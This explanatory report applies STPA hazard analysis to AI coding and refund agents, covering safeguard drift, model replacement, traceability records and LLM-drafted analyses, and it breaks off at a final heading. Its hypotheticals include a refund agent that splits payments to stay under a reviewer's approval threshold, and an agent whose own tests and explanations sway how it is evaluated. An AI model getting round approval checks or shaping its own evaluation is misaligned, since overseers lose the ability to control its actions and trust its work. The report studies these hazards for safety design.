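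The analysis produced four patterns. In one, called correlated drift, all the safeguards loosen together. The policies that shape the work of the developer, the agent, the reviewers and the monitoring team each change for sensible reasons. Exceptions to permissions accumulate, someone deletes a monitoring rule that has never caught anything, and the review rules stay the same while the amount of code grows. The same pressures, mainly productivity, trust and fatigue from too many alerts, drive all these changes, so they all reduce the margin of safety.

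Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the sandbox, the reviewer and the monitor each independently miss one harmful change in ten. One harmful change in 1,000 then gets past all three. If drift raises each miss rate to three in ten, 27 in 1,000 get past. If the three also come to miss the same changes, the number approaches 300 in 1,000. An analyst who checked only whether all three safeguards still existed would not detect either change.

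In another pattern, the agent's own code becomes, over some months, much of the standard by which people judge its code. The agent writes code, tests and documentation, reviewers accept them, and the agent reads them as background for its next task. If the agent often fails to check whether a login has expired, its tests will probably not check for that either, and later code with the same flaw will pass them. In this way an AI system could come to influence its own evaluation without anyone intending it, a hazard that the STPA of the same company barely explained.

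The agent can also influence its reviewer directly. It delivers its code with an explanation, and a person who reads the explanation first tends to confirm that the code does what the agent intended instead of asking what else it does. The researchers argue that this affects careful reviewers as well as hurried ones. Giving reviewers more time would therefore not be enough. Reviewers could instead read the code before the explanation, though the researchers did not test this.

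In the remaining pattern, the gap appears suddenly when the company replaces the AI model. The agent's behaviour changes, but the monitoring thresholds and review rules still suit the old model. This is most likely when staff get access to a new model before anyone has finished testing it or adjusted the monitors.

The researchers derived all four patterns from public documents and observed none of them. This is a serious limitation for FRAM in particular, because FRAM is meant for studying how people really work, and company documents describe how they are supposed to work. A language model also helped suggest candidate patterns. The researchers discarded two candidates, one because the company's assumed controls made it unrealistic and the other because it amounted to ordinary software maintenance. They also assumed that the agent does not try to evade its monitors, so the patterns do not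 cover evasion.

Some of the patterns are more speculative than others. Something like correlated drift happened in the radar aircraft and at NASA, so it would be surprising if AI companies were immune. The gap after a change of AI model follows almost directly from how monitors are tuned, but its size is unknown. Finding out how strongly an agent's explanation sways a reviewer would take an experiment, and the analysis includes no measurements.

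The researchers had to make one change to FRAM, which normally assumes that technology varies little and people vary a lot. They dropped this assumption for the coding agent, because its output varies as much as a person's but appears at machine speed.

### A new AI model in the same box

Rismani and colleagues raise a similar concern. Drawing on their case studies, PHASE adds a class of loss scenarios to step four in which retraining, an update or wider use changes a system's capabilities faster than its safeguards adapt. They describe this class as unique to AI because analysts have usually applied STPA to systems with fixed capabilities.

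That claim is too strong in general, as the pacemakers show, but it is more convincing for retraining. When engineers change a conventional program, they can usually identify the lines they changed and the functions that depend on them. Retraining an AI model can change its behaviour on tasks that nobody meant to affect. A reinforcement learning agent that keeps learning during use, as the insulin agent might, has no single date of change.

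PHASE also shows where such changes belong in a control structure. A change in what the AI model produces affects the control actions it sends or the information it passes on. A change in what it has learned affects its process model, and a change in how people evaluate it affects the feedback to its developers. This helps an analyst who already knows that something has changed, but any of these changes can happen without requiring anything in the drawing to be added, removed or relabeled.

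The diagram's labels name functions so that it doesn't have to change when a new AI model performs the same ones. The shop could therefore replace the AI model, compare the system with the diagram box by box, and find no differences.

Suppose a refund agent gets a new AI model that puts more weight on helping customers quickly. A customer is owed $390, and any refund above $200 has to wait for the reviewer, so the agent pays $195 twice. The old model had never split a refund, and the analysts had assumed one payment per order. The control action is still "issue refund" and the threshold is still $200, but the reviewer no longer sees some of the refunds that the threshold was meant to catch. The table of unsafe control actions (UCAs) needs a new entry for a payment that is part of a larger sum requiring approval.

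Much of the old analysis still applies. The shop still wants to avoid the same losses, so the hazards and safety constraints stay the same, as does the list of control actions. Conclusions that relied on how the old AI model behaved may no longer hold. These include cells the analysts marked as safe, loss scenarios they dismissed as implausible, and test results. People who work with the agent may also have outdated expectations. A reviewer who has learned which mistakes the old AI model made will look for those and may overlook new ones.

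For this reason, Leveson requires analysts to record the assumptions behind an analysis where they can find them again. If the reason beside a cell reads "the agent makes one payment per order", the shop can test the new AI model on a few hundred orders to see whether that is still true. If the cell contains only a dash, the analysts have to work out why their predecessors put it there or analyze the cell again from the beginning.

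## Revising the structure when the architecture changes

Recorded assumptions help only if somebody looks them up when the system changes. The procedure below is for planned changes. It draws on the handbook, Leveson's 2011 book and research on change impact analysis, in which engineers work out what else a change affects.

1. Record the change as edits to the control structure.
2. Follow the traceability links from each edit to the beliefs, UCAs, loss scenarios and constraints that depend on it.
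3. Re-examine those items.
4. Approve the result as a new baseline, a dated version of the structure and its analysis.

### Where the four steps come from

Judging by what a control structure contains, an edit to one adds, removes or alters a controller, a control action, a feedback path, a controlled process or a responsibility. The idea of formally recording the change comes from research on safety cases. *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017) outlines a method for car software that starts from a model of the system, its safety case, the links between the two and a "delta" that describes the change. It produces an annotated copy of the safety case showing what the change affects.

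Leveson and Thomas count a new environment, a new purpose, and a switch in suppliers or maintenance practices as changes to a system, along with upgrades. Some of these changes may not alter any box or arrow in the drawing, but the record still needs room for them. It should also give the reason for each change and the risk the change is meant to reduce. Safety staff ask about both during change analysis, according to *Leveraging Traceability to Integrate Safety Analysis Artifacts into the Software Development Process* (2023).

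The handbook advises analysts to follow the links. They should be able to trace a change to specific hazards or show that it affects none. In the handbook's analysis of wheel brakes, each constraint is listed with its unsafe control action and a short reason. For example, the crew must not switch off the brake controller during automatic braking, because this disarms it. If a later design keeps automatic braking armed without that controller, an engineer can see from the reason that the constraint may no longer be necessary. Software such as the tool in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) can do some of the tracing.

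Leveson's book also links the hazard analysis to the assumptions behind it. In one example, TCAS, which warns pilots of possible collisions, has to work for aircraft that approach each other at up to 1,200 knots horizontally and 10,000 feet per minute vertically. These figures depend on the aircraft performance and separation rules of the time. If regulators let aircraft fly closer together, engineers must find every part of the hazard analysis that relied on the old distances. Leveson warns that without a record of these links, repeating the analysis could be enormously expensive or even impractical.

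For the third step, *Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (2021) describes an algorithm that marks each element of a safety case for revision, rechecking or reuse. Analysts could put the same labels on the cells of a UCA table, though this too is an inference. A cell marked for rechecking may still be correct, but someone has to check it against the new structure.

The fourth step is inferred from Leveson's rule that a company must evaluate a planned change before making it and must assign someone to enforce this. That person needs the authority to refuse the change. Without an approved baseline, whoever analyses the next change cannot tell which drawing to compare it with.

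### What each kind of change reopens

The next table follows from the logic of STPA rather than from a published list.

| Change | Effect on the drawing | What the analysts reopen |
|---|---|---|
| New control action | A new arrow or label | Four new cells; the controller's responsibilities and feedback; older control actions on the same process, which may conflict with the new one |
| Removed feedback | An arrow disappears | Every belief that relied on the feedback, and the loss scenarios for control actions based on those beliefs |
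| Removed or merged controller | A box disappears | Its responsibilities, control actions and messages, each of which needs a new owner or a reason for dropping it; the workload of the new owner |
| Shifted authority | Possibly none | The rows of the controller that gains authority and of the one that loses it; the handover between them |
| Replaced AI model | None | Cells, scenarios and test results that relied on the old AI model's behaviour; the expectations of the people who oversee it |

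The effect of removing feedback is easy to underestimate because the UCA table keeps the same number of cells. If the shop stopped sending its operations team the daily record of refunds paid, the table would not change, but the team would be much more likely to fail to suspend the agent in time.

Merging controllers can remove a task along with the old box, as it did with the spoken warnings when Uber merged its two vehicle operators' jobs. An analyst who listed every arrow of the old box and wrote a new owner beside each would have found that the arrow for the warnings had no new owner.

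### Version 2 of the refund agent

The invented refund agent now changes in three ways at once. The shop adds a second AI agent to check for fraud, and the refund agent requests a check before each payment. The fraud agent can block all refunds to a customer by placing a hold on their account, and can later lift the hold. The shop also raises the threshold for reviewer approval, so a reviewer must now approve refunds above $1,000 instead of $200. Finally, the shop replaces the refund agent's AI model.

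This sketch leaves out customers' messages, the order and return records, and the daily record of refunds paid, which the shop added after reviewing version 1.

```
  Operations team             Reviewer
     |          ^              |    ^
     | set      | weekly       |    | refund
     | refund   | refund       |    | request
     | limit,   | totals       |    |
     | suspend  |      approve |    |
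     | agent    |    or reject |    |
     v          |              v    |
  +----------------------------------------+ request +-------------+
  |              Refund agent              |-------->| Fraud agent |
  |                                        |<--------|             |
  +----------------------------------------+ result  +-------------+
          |               ^                              |     ^
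          | issue         | payment          place hold, |     | hold
          | refund        | status             lift hold |     | status
          v               |                              v     |
  +----------------------------------------------------------------+
  |                        Payment accounts                        |
  +----------------------------------------------------------------+
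```

The request for a fraud check runs sideways because the refund agent sets off the check but does not supervise the fraud agent and cannot overrule it. Placing and lifting a hold are separate control actions, since they happen at different times and either can come too late. Version 2 therefore has six control actions and 24 cells, and these eight are new:

| Control action | Withheld | Given | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or kept up too long |
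|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place hold | A thief goes on collecting refunds through a stolen account [H-1] | A customer cannot get money that the shop owes them [H-2] | The hold begins after the refund agent has paid the thief [H-1] | Does not apply, because ending a hold is a separate control action |
| Lift hold | An honest customer remains blocked past the promised date [H-2] | The fraud agent confuses two similar accounts and unblocks the thief's [H-1] | The hold ends before the customer has regained control of the account [H-1] | Does not apply, because lifting a hold is a single act |

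The new drawing also shows that nobody controls the fraud agent. If it wrongly blocks 300 customers, the operations team can suspend the refund agent, but that would not help, and the holds would stop any refunds the reviewer approves. The shop needs a way to suspend the fraud agent or overrule its holds. Either would add a seventh control action and four more cells to the table.

Together, the three changes require the analyst to recheck 14 of the 16 old cells. An analyst who compared the two drawings and worked only on what was new would miss them. The higher threshold adds no arrow, but it changes two responsibilities: the reviewer now decides only on requests above $1,000, and the refund agent pays all others without approval. The new AI model adds no arrow and changes no responsibility.

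| Old control action | Cells to reopen | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Issue refund | 4 | The agent must wait for a fraud check, needs no approval between $200 and $1,000, and has a new AI model |
| Approve or reject refund | 3 | The reviewer sees only the largest refunds and knows nothing about holds |
| Set refund limit | 3 | The limit may now be lower than the review threshold |
| Suspend agent | 4 | The operations team must catch mistakes that the reviewer used to see, and the fault may be in the fraud agent |

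The row about the refund limit is the easiest to overlook because the operations team has not changed the limit. Suppose the limit is $800. In version 1, every refund between $200 and $800 went to the reviewer. In version 2, the agent needs no approval below $1,000 and may not pay more than $800, so the reviewer never receives a request. The drawing still shows the reviewer's box and both its arrows, but they are no longer used.

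The duration cell for "issue refund" may also need revising. It was marked as not applicable in version 1 because the agent made only one payment per order. If the new AI model pays a $900 refund in two halves, it could stop after the first and leave the customer $450 short.

The two UCAs written out for version 1 keep their wording, but their loss scenarios need rechecking. UCA-2, for example, is the failure to suspend the agent. In version 2, the fraud agent might clear a series of false claims, and the refund agent would then pay them as its instructions require. The team might inspect the refund agent, find nothing wrong with it and let it continue.

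Every cell needs new work except the duration cells for setting a limit and for deciding on a request, because both actions are still single acts. The threshold would have been easier to trace if the version 1 analysts had recorded it as an assumption and linked it to the cells that relied on it. Somebody has just changed the threshold, but version 2 still has no controller with the authority to do so.

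### A design that changed while the analysts were drawing it

KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm was preparing an electric research car and a Scania truck for a competition in May 2016, where they would coordinate with other vehicles by radio. The tasks included merging two convoys and crossing a T-junction. In *Applying Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis in the Context of Cooperative Driving*, Oscarsson, Stolz-Sundnes and others (2016) describe an STPA of the vehicles' control module, which their colleagues were still designing.

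The architecture changed several times before the control structure was finished, often because the team found design flaws when they checked parts of the structure. The developers worked in short cycles, so they could fix these flaws at once. Drawing the structure also meant settling questions the design had left open, such as what the supervisory controller was responsible for and how data reached some of the software that drove the car.

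The final structure had nine control loops, and workshops with the developers produced 98 UCAs from them. In one UCA, the supervisory controller switches on cooperative cruise control without specifying which vehicle to follow. One possible cause is that the radio link and the car's own perception fail at the same time.

Oscarsson and colleagues don't say how many hours redrawing took, but they found the search for causes the hardest and most time-consuming part of STPA. They describe this search as a brainstorming session that ended when nobody could think of another cause. A team whose design is still changing should settle the structure and the UCAs before writing many loss scenarios, because the scenarios take the most time to redo.

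The developers also dealt with many UCAs by changing the architecture. Each change may create other UCAs, and the paper does not explain how the team tracked which version of the architecture each UCA referred to. Tracking this mattered less in a project with two vehicles and a handful of analysts who met regularly than it would in a system already in public use. The team thought well of STPA, but nobody analysed the module with another method for comparison.

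### Systems that change themselves

Some systems change their own structure while they run, which leaves no time for anyone to redraw the diagram. In *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, Diemert and Weber (2023) include these changes in the control structure itself. They divide the system into a managed part, which does the work, and a managing part, which monitors and reconfigures the managed part. Reconfiguring is then a control action like any other, and analysts can ask when giving, withholding or delaying it would be unsafe.

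The reference structure splits the managing part into four controllers. A monitor gathers information, an analyser works out the options, a planner chooses among them and an executor carries out the choice. All four share a store of knowledge, which serves as their process model.

Diemert and Weber keep the usual steps of STPA and add one after the drawing of the structure, in which analysts classify each adaptation:

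- Type 0 does not affect any function that is critical to safety.
- Type I selects from a fixed set of configurations, all of which engineers have shown to be safe in any conditions.
- Type II also selects from a fixed set, but each configuration is safe only in certain conditions, which the system must check first.
- Type III can produce configurations that nobody could show to be safe beforehand, so the system has to assess each one as it runs.

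The type determines the minimum that analysts must consider. For Type II, this includes a monitor that is slow to report a change in conditions. Type III adds a failure to switch to a safe fallback. Analysts can revisit the classification if they later find it was wrong.

Under this scheme, a refund agent that switched between approved sets of tools would be Type I or Type II, depending on whether each set was safe in all conditions. An agent that started new agents and decided what tools to give them would be Type III.

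Diemert and Weber tested the method on a water heater of their own design and on two systems from the research literature, a wireless sensor network and an underwater vehicle.

| System | Type | Hazards | UCAs | Loss scenarios | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water heater | II | 1 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| Sensor network | III | 2 | 29 | 33 | 48 |
| Underwater vehicle | III | 3 | 45 | 60 | 50 |

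The sensor network has to report incidents to security staff. In one scenario, interference stops some sensors from transmitting, and the network should reconfigure itself. But its goals conflict, so the planner finds no configuration that meets them all and sends no plan. The network stays as it is, and the staff never hear of an incident. An analysis that covered only the sensors and their radio links would have missed the planner's role in the failure.

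Diemert and Weber did not compare the method with ordinary STPA, so the counts show that it can produce results, but not that it finds more. They wrote only one or two scenarios for each UCA and have not tested whether other analysts would get similar results. The method also assumes a managing part with the four controllers. In an agent built on a language model, a single AI model may do all four jobs, which would leave the analyst with no separate planner or executor to examine.

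### One diagram per mode, or one for all permitted changes

Many systems switch between a few known modes rather than reconfiguring themselves in open-ended ways. A car, for example, may drive itself or leave the driving to a person. Analysts can draw one diagram for each mode, as Rismani and colleagues did for the optional and compulsory versions of the sepsis alert, or a single diagram that includes the commands for switching modes.

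*Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, by Baumgart and Punnekkat, uses a single diagram for a quarry in a Volvo research project. A fleet control system directs driverless haulers that carry crushed rock, and a person with a remote control can take over any one of them, for instance to remove it for repair. The diagram shows this handover as a series of control actions. The operator requests control, and fleet control grants or rejects the request. If it grants the request, it tells the hauler to obey the remote control. A similar exchange returns the hauler to the fleet.

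A first session produced 15 unsafe control actions. In one of them, fleet control tells a hauler to switch to remote control when nobody has asked for it, and the hauler may keep moving with no controller connected. A diagram of normal operation would show fleet control in charge of the hauler, and a diagram of remote operation would show the operator in charge, but neither would include the command that leaves it with no controller.

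Separate diagrams are easier to read, and they suit changes that happen rarely and by a formal decision, such as a change to a hospital's rule about its alert. They become impractical when several things can change independently. If the refund agent can be active or suspended, the fraud agent running or down, and the reviewer on or off duty, analysts need eight diagrams. A single diagram avoids this, but some of its arrows are valid only part of the time, so analysts have to state the mode in the context of each UCA.

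The single diagram seems better as the master copy when a mode can change during operation. Analysts can still extract a view of each mode from it, much as Rejzek and colleagues extract views at different levels of detail. Its main limitation is that it covers only the changes someone thought to permit.

An analysis can overlook a change of driver even when the control structure includes it. Yang, Di and colleagues, in *Identifying Effective STPA Control Structures to Characterize SOTIF Areas 1,2,3, and 4*, call for a "dynamic control structure" for a car that drives itself on motorways, but their diagram is fixed. It has one controller for the goal of the trip, one for manoeuvres and one for steering and speed. The top controller keeps reassessing whether the car can safely reach its goal, and it may suggest that the user take over or put the car into a minimal-risk condition. This is a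 reasonable way to include a change of driver in a fixed diagram. But the ten unsafe control actions they list all concern steering and speed, and none covers offering control to a user who is not ready for it.

Some modes also overlap. With some kinds of lane-keeping assistance, the driver and the car steer at the same time, which a pair of diagrams labelled "driver" and "automation" would leave out. Monkhouse and Ward (2024), in *A Hazard Analysis Approach for Automated Driving Shared Control*, argue that this overlap requires a different way of modelling the driver in the control structure, because the person and the machine share the detailed control of the car as well as the supervision.

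Baumgart and Punnekkat think that STPA is essentially suited to static systems. One reason they give is that it examines one control action at a time, so it cannot find dangerous combinations. Another is that the diagram does not show each machine's state, so analysts may not notice when two machines disagree. The second objection is only partly right, because loss scenarios in ordinary STPA cover cases where a controller has wrong information, such as a hauler's incorrect record of who controls it. STPA does lack a systematic search through all the combinations of states. In *A State-based Extension to STPA for Safety-Critical System-of-Systems*, Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat add Petri nets for this purpose, a type of diagram that can reveal inconsistent states.

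Combinations are a more serious problem for systems like version 2 of the refund agent. Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, describe nine ways controllers work together, including transfers of authority, changes in hierarchy, and controllers that join or leave. They propose a generic structure that shows all nine in one drawing, and then look for unsafe combinations of control actions. If two controllers can each give or withhold two commands, there are 2⁴, or 16, combinations. With three controllers there are 2⁶, or 64, so the researchers developed an algorithm to keep the number manageable.

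One combination worth checking for the refund agent is that neither it nor the fraud agent acts. The refund agent is waiting for the result of a fraud check, and the fraud agent has placed no hold because the request never arrived. Each looks harmless alone, since a short wait is normal and most customers should have no hold. Together they leave a customer unpaid, with no hold on record to explain why.

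In his MIT dissertation, Kopeikin (2024) applied the full method to a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This is better evidence than a count of unsafe control actions, but it comes from a single case analyzed by the method's developer.

### When a partial revision is not enough

Partial revision saves work only if the links identify the parts that the change affects. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) warns that the effects of a change may not be obvious, and presents a method that automatically highlights some kinds of effect. *Comprehensive Change Impact Analysis Applied to Advanced Automotive Systems* (2024) describes the same difficulty at carmakers, which develop vehicles incrementally and may struggle to see how one change affects the safety of the whole vehicle.

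Analysts also have to decide how far to follow the links. The algorithm that marks elements for revision, rechecking or reuse has one procedure that follows only direct dependencies and another that also follows all the indirect ones. In the refund example, direct links lead from the review threshold to the responsibilities of the reviewer and the refund agent, and from there to the rows for approving and issuing refunds. They don't lead to the refund limit, which belongs to the operations team. An analyst who continues through the shared safety constraints and hazards will reach the refund limit, but also every other cell in the table.

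For a structure as small as this one, the shop may as well do a full review, since 22 of the 24 cells need work anyway. In a structure with hundreds of control actions, a partial revision can save weeks. It is unsafe when the old links cannot be expected to cover the change, as in these cases:

- The losses, the hazards or the purpose of the system have changed, and every UCA depends on them.
- A new controller acts on a process that others already control, so the old analysis contains no links between its commands and theirs.
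- The company has replaced an AI model, and nobody recorded which conclusions relied on the old one.
- An incident has shown that the approved baseline was wrong.
- Many small revisions have accumulated, each of which somebody checked only against the one before.

These criteria are inferences, but Leveson's book supports the one about incidents. It says that a company should find out which weakness in its development process allowed a flaw, and whether that weakness has left other flaws in the system. A missing UCA might be an isolated oversight, or the analysts might have left out a whole group of controllers, and the company would need a wider review to find out which.

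The book also says that when a system cannot do its job without breaking a safety requirement, the company should reconsider the entire control structure instead of waiving the requirement. Leveson's example to follow is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's safety programme for nuclear submarines, which in more than 45 years waived its requirements for only one submarine, in 1967. The Navy lost that submarine and its crew less than a year later. The book does not establish that the waiver caused the loss, so the programme's long record of refusing waivers is the better argument for this approach.

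A team that updates its agents every week cannot review everything each time. It could make partial revisions as changes are made and schedule a full review once a year, with an extra one whenever a change meets any of the criteria above. The yearly interval is arbitrary, and a team that had just found several missing UCAs would have reason to shorten it.

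## Storing the structure so that changes can be traced

Software can trace a change only if the links between elements are stored in a form it can read, and a picture in a slide deck stores none. If a box labelled "refund agent" appears on four slides and someone renames it on three, no program will flag the fourth, because the label is only text. If someone deletes an arrow, its rows stay in the UCA table, which is probably in a separate spreadsheet. Checking for these errors by hand soon becomes impractical. According to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, 20 control actions can lead to 80 UCAs and, with four types of scenario for each, 320 loss scenarios.

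A structured record holds the same information as data. Every item has an identifier that stays the same when the item's name changes and is never reused after the item is deleted. Every link has a type, such as "sent by" or "leads to", so a program can go from a control action to its hazards without collecting everything else linked to it. The record also lists the assumptions behind the analysis, its owner, its date, and the system version it describes.

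### A record of one control action

This is how the invented shop might record its refund agent's main control action, partway through the revision for version 2:

```
id: CA-1
name: issue refund
sent_by: E-3             # refund agent
sent_to: E-5             # payment accounts
responsibility: R-4
feedback: F-3            # payment status
cells:
  withheld: not yet re-examined
  given: not yet re-examined       # UCA-1, leads to H-1
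  timing: not yet re-examined
  duration: not yet re-examined    # was "not applicable" because of A-1
assumptions:
  - A-1                  # the agent makes one payment per order
  - A-2                  # a reviewer approves every refund above $1,000
owner: head of payments
edited: 2026-12-01
system_version: 2
ai_model: exact name and version
```

The assumptions have their own identifiers so that other control actions can link to them. If "set refund limit" also links to A-2, a search for A-2 will find its row, which was the easiest to overlook when the shop raised its review threshold. The last line is there because the shop can replace the AI model without changing anything else in the record.

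The format resembles the Eclipse Foundation's *STPA results schema*, which recommends plain text files and defines a table for each kind of item. In that schema, every control action has a sender and a receiver, and several UCAs can share one context. Each cell of the UCA analysis is marked unsafe, safe, not applicable or not yet analysed. The "not yet analysed" mark keeps unfinished cells from being mistaken for safe ones.

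The schema has no columns for the owner, the date or the system version. It also stores responsibilities as plain text under each controller, without identifiers, so a UCA cannot link to one. Version control partly fills these gaps by recording who made each edit and when, but the last person to edit the file may not be the person accountable for the analysis.

### Contexts that software can list

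Software can easily create four cells for a control action. It cannot do much with the contexts inside them if analysts write those as free text. Thomas (2013), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, his MIT dissertation, writes a UCA's source controller, type, control action and context as a formal structure:

(SC, T, CA, Co)

The type is either "provided" or "not provided". The context is a set of conditions, each pairing a variable with one of its values, such as "train motion: stopped". No variable may appear twice in a context. The combination must be able to cause one of the system's hazards.

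A program can generate every combination that meets all of these requirements except the last. Engineers then remove the harmless ones. They don't have to think of new combinations as long as the list of variables and values is complete, including values such as a partly open door.

Software could also do the removing if it had a complete, accurate model of every component's behavior, but such a model rarely exists early in a design. *FASR* (2026) addresses this part of the problem with a tool that uses engineering models and formal methods to identify UCAs automatically.

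One of Thomas's examples is a controller that opens the doors of a train. Four variables matter: whether the train is moving, whether there is an emergency, whether the train is at a platform, and whether someone is in the doorway. Each has two values, so there are 16 contexts in which the controller could fail to open the doors. They fit into six rows of a table because some variables make no difference in some contexts. For instance, one row covers all eight contexts in which the train is moving, because keeping the doors closed then causes none of the listed hazards.

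Timing does not fit into the two types, so Thomas adds columns where analysts record whether the command would be hazardous if given too early or too late. He handles duration by treating "stop opening doors" as a separate control action.

The same structure lets a program search for contexts in which giving a command and withholding it would both be hazardous. The controller then has no safe choice, so the engineers have to change something else. Thomas gives the example of a fire on a moving train, where closed doors could trap passengers and open doors could let them fall. The designers could let passengers escape into other carriages and have the train brake.

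For the refund agent, "issue refund" might start with two variables. The first is whether the refund is owed and unpaid, already paid, or never owed, and the second is whether the account belongs to the customer or to someone else. This gives six contexts and, with two types, 12 combinations. Suppose the shop then discovers that its new AI model splits refunds. The analysts add a variable for whether a payment covers the whole sum or only part of it, and the program lists 24 combinations. It can keep the old results for the 12 that cover the whole sum, because the old analysis assumed full payment. It marks the other 12 as not yet analysed.

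A program can handle several other changes in the same way. For a new control action, it lists a full set of combinations. When someone removes a feedback path, it can compare the feedback the controller still receives with the variables in its contexts, since Thomas requires a controller's process model to contain all of them. But for a new AI model, the program lists nothing new until a person notices something like the split refunds.

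Thomas also arranges variables in a hierarchy that runs from the hazards down to details of the equipment. In a machine that treats tumours with protons, for example, the area that the beam hits depends on the patient's position, which depends on the position of the table. If engineers replace the table, they can follow the hierarchy up to the hazards that the table affects instead of repeating the whole analysis.

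For large tables, analysts can write rules that software applies to every row. In a nuclear plant example, one rule covers an operator who closes a steam valve while the other cooling systems are inadequate, which risks overheating the reactor. The rule matches eight of the table's 16 rows. After a design change, analysts can correct the rule and have the software fill in the table again.

### Text files, editors and system models

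The Eclipse schema belongs to the Trustable Software Framework (TSF), whose users keep their analysis as text files in Git, the version control system most programmers use. A change to the software and the matching change to its analysis can then go through the same review. Eclipse numbers the items so that the text and the diagram correspond. If an arrow is labelled C1, the commands it stands for are C1.1, C1.2 and so on.

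Codethink, a software company, releases its operating system every month with an up-to-date assurance case (the argument and evidence that the product can be trusted). *TSF process feedback, part 4*, by Sam Thursfield, describes how the company keeps the case current. When an engineer edits a file that a statement in the case relies on, a tool marks the statement as suspect, and an expert must confirm that it is still true. Thursfield says these reviews also catch mistakes in the code, so the team rarely has to undo a change later. But they slow development, and a one-line change that only removes blank space can require four reviewers.

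The engineer who makes the change initially marks the statement as reviewed, even if they are not the expert. Unless a second person notices this and calls the expert in, the record will show a review that nobody qualified has done. Thursfield also warns that storing something in Git doesn't make engineers update it. Images and diagrams are the most likely to go out of date, because nobody can search them or review them line by line.

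Version control cannot reveal a control action that was never recorded in the files. Codethink found such a gap in the STPA of its Safety Monitor, a program that watches other programs and stops signalling to an external device if one of them fails to report. The device then puts the system into a safe state. In one test, the signals should have stopped after 135 seconds but stopped after 117 on average. While investigating, the engineers found log messages about a "pause" command that was missing from the control structure. Any program could use this command to stop the monitoring of another, and it was enabled by default. The team added it as a control action, analysed it, and asked the monitor's developers to make users enable it explicitly.

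A dedicated STPA editor can keep diagrams up to date by drawing them from the text. PASTA, an extension for the Visual Studio Code editor, does this and also checks the analysis for errors (Petzold and von Hanxleden, 2023, *Tool Support for System-Theoretic Process Analysis*). In 2023, Petzold and von Hanxleden still planned to add suggestions about which items to re-examine after a change. Kiel University, where PASTA comes from, offered this task as a bachelor's thesis. According to the thesis notice, analysts may change an item late in the process and then have to find everything that depends on it.

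XSTAMPP, an older editor, stores each item in XML, a structured text format that other programs can read. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016), in *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach*, extend it to testing. The software turns safety requirements into logical formulas and checks them against a model of the program's behaviour. It then generates test cases and a table linking each test to its requirement. They tried this on a Lego robot with adaptive cruise control. After a change, the software can regenerate the formulas and tests, but engineers must make sure the behaviour model still matches the program.

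Their formal definition of a control structure consists of five sets: controllers, actuators, sensors, controlled processes and control actions. It omits the connections between them, so if a company rerouted a command from one process to another, comparing the five sets before and after would reveal no difference.

Some analyses can start without such software. According to the documentation of CAIRIS, a design tool that generates diagrams and links for STPA, pen and paper are entirely appropriate for early exploration.

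Companies that already describe their products in SysML, a modelling language for systems engineering, can put the control structure in the same model. In an example from OMG, the consortium that maintains SysML, one diagram defines the elements of a headlamp system and another connects them with control actions and feedback. A link called "RelevantTo" connects each UCA to its control action. If an engineer renames an element, the new name appears in every diagram that uses it, including the design diagrams.

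This works best when the control structure and the design have the same elements. Design models often show hardware instead of functions and leave out people, in which case somebody has to maintain the links between the two. In any of these tools, a search can find UCA-2 after an edit to "suspend agent", but only someone who knows the operations team can judge whether the team would still act in time.

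### Analyses drafted by language models

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* combines a structured record with a language model that drafts part of the analysis. Its software represents each loss, hazard and UCA as a Python object with links to other objects. It can read a control structure drawn in draw.io, a free diagram program, and turn the boxes and arrows into data. Programmers can also attach STPA responsibilities to parts of their own code, and make the program stop with an error if a part has none.

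People define the losses and hazards and draw the control structure. The language model receives these, including an image of the diagram, and proposes UCAs and loss scenarios, which an engineer accepts or rejects. The researchers tested this with GPT-4o on the handbook's aircraft brake example. Annotators judged 39 of 50 proposed UCAs correct and useful, six correct but useless, and five incorrect. They rated 49 of the 50 loss scenarios correct and useful. In earlier studies that the paper cites, at most half of the output was correct.

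The result for loss scenarios is weaker than it looks, because the prompt included hazards from unrelated systems and 22 of the 50 scenarios were linked to those. The annotators accepted all 22, including one in which a communication error stops a satellite from collecting data. Such a scenario may be plausible, but it doesn't help someone analysing an aircraft's brakes. The test was also small, and the handbook may have been in GPT-4o's training data. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its error rate is a poor guide to current AI models.

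In another test, the language model was asked to decide which hazards lead to which losses in five of the handbook's examples. It agreed with the handbook on 66 of 75 pairs. In the other nine, it proposed a link that the handbook lacks, and at least one of these links was right. The handbook lists a hazard in which a non-patient is exposed to radiation, but does not link it to the loss that covers injury to non-patients. A language model could therefore help to find missing links in an existing record, where an engineer can dismiss a false suggestion in a moment.

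In Constitutional Meta-STPA, the tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, ordinary code creates a slot in the UCA table for every combination of controller, control action and UCA type. The language model has to fill each slot with a UCA or a reason why none applies, so it cannot skip a type. However, the model also drafts the control structure from a short description of the system, and any control action it leaves out gets no slots.

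The researchers had five language models analyse an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing. GPT-4o produced an average of 45 UCAs per system and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. With four slots for each control action, 45 UCAs require at least 11 control actions on average and 183 require at least 45, so much of the difference probably comes from the control structures, although the paper describes it as a difference in thoroughness. A longer list could mean the model found more commands, or only that it divided the same commands more finely. The paper gives no error rate for the structures, because no safety engineers had scored the analyses.

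The tool also handles missing answers badly. One of the AI models, DeepSeek V3, returned incomplete text for eight slots, and the tool marked them "not applicable". The tool's log records the failures, but someone who read only the table could mistake these entries for considered judgements. "Not yet analysed", as in Eclipse's schema, would be a better entry.

The tool keeps more careful records of its runs. For each run, it saves the AI model's name, version and settings, along with hashes of the system description and of the written rules that guide the analysis. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any edit to the file changes it. An engineer can compare hashes to check whether two analyses started from the same description and rules. If the hashes differ, the engineer still has to find out what changed and whether it matters.

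### Comparing two versions

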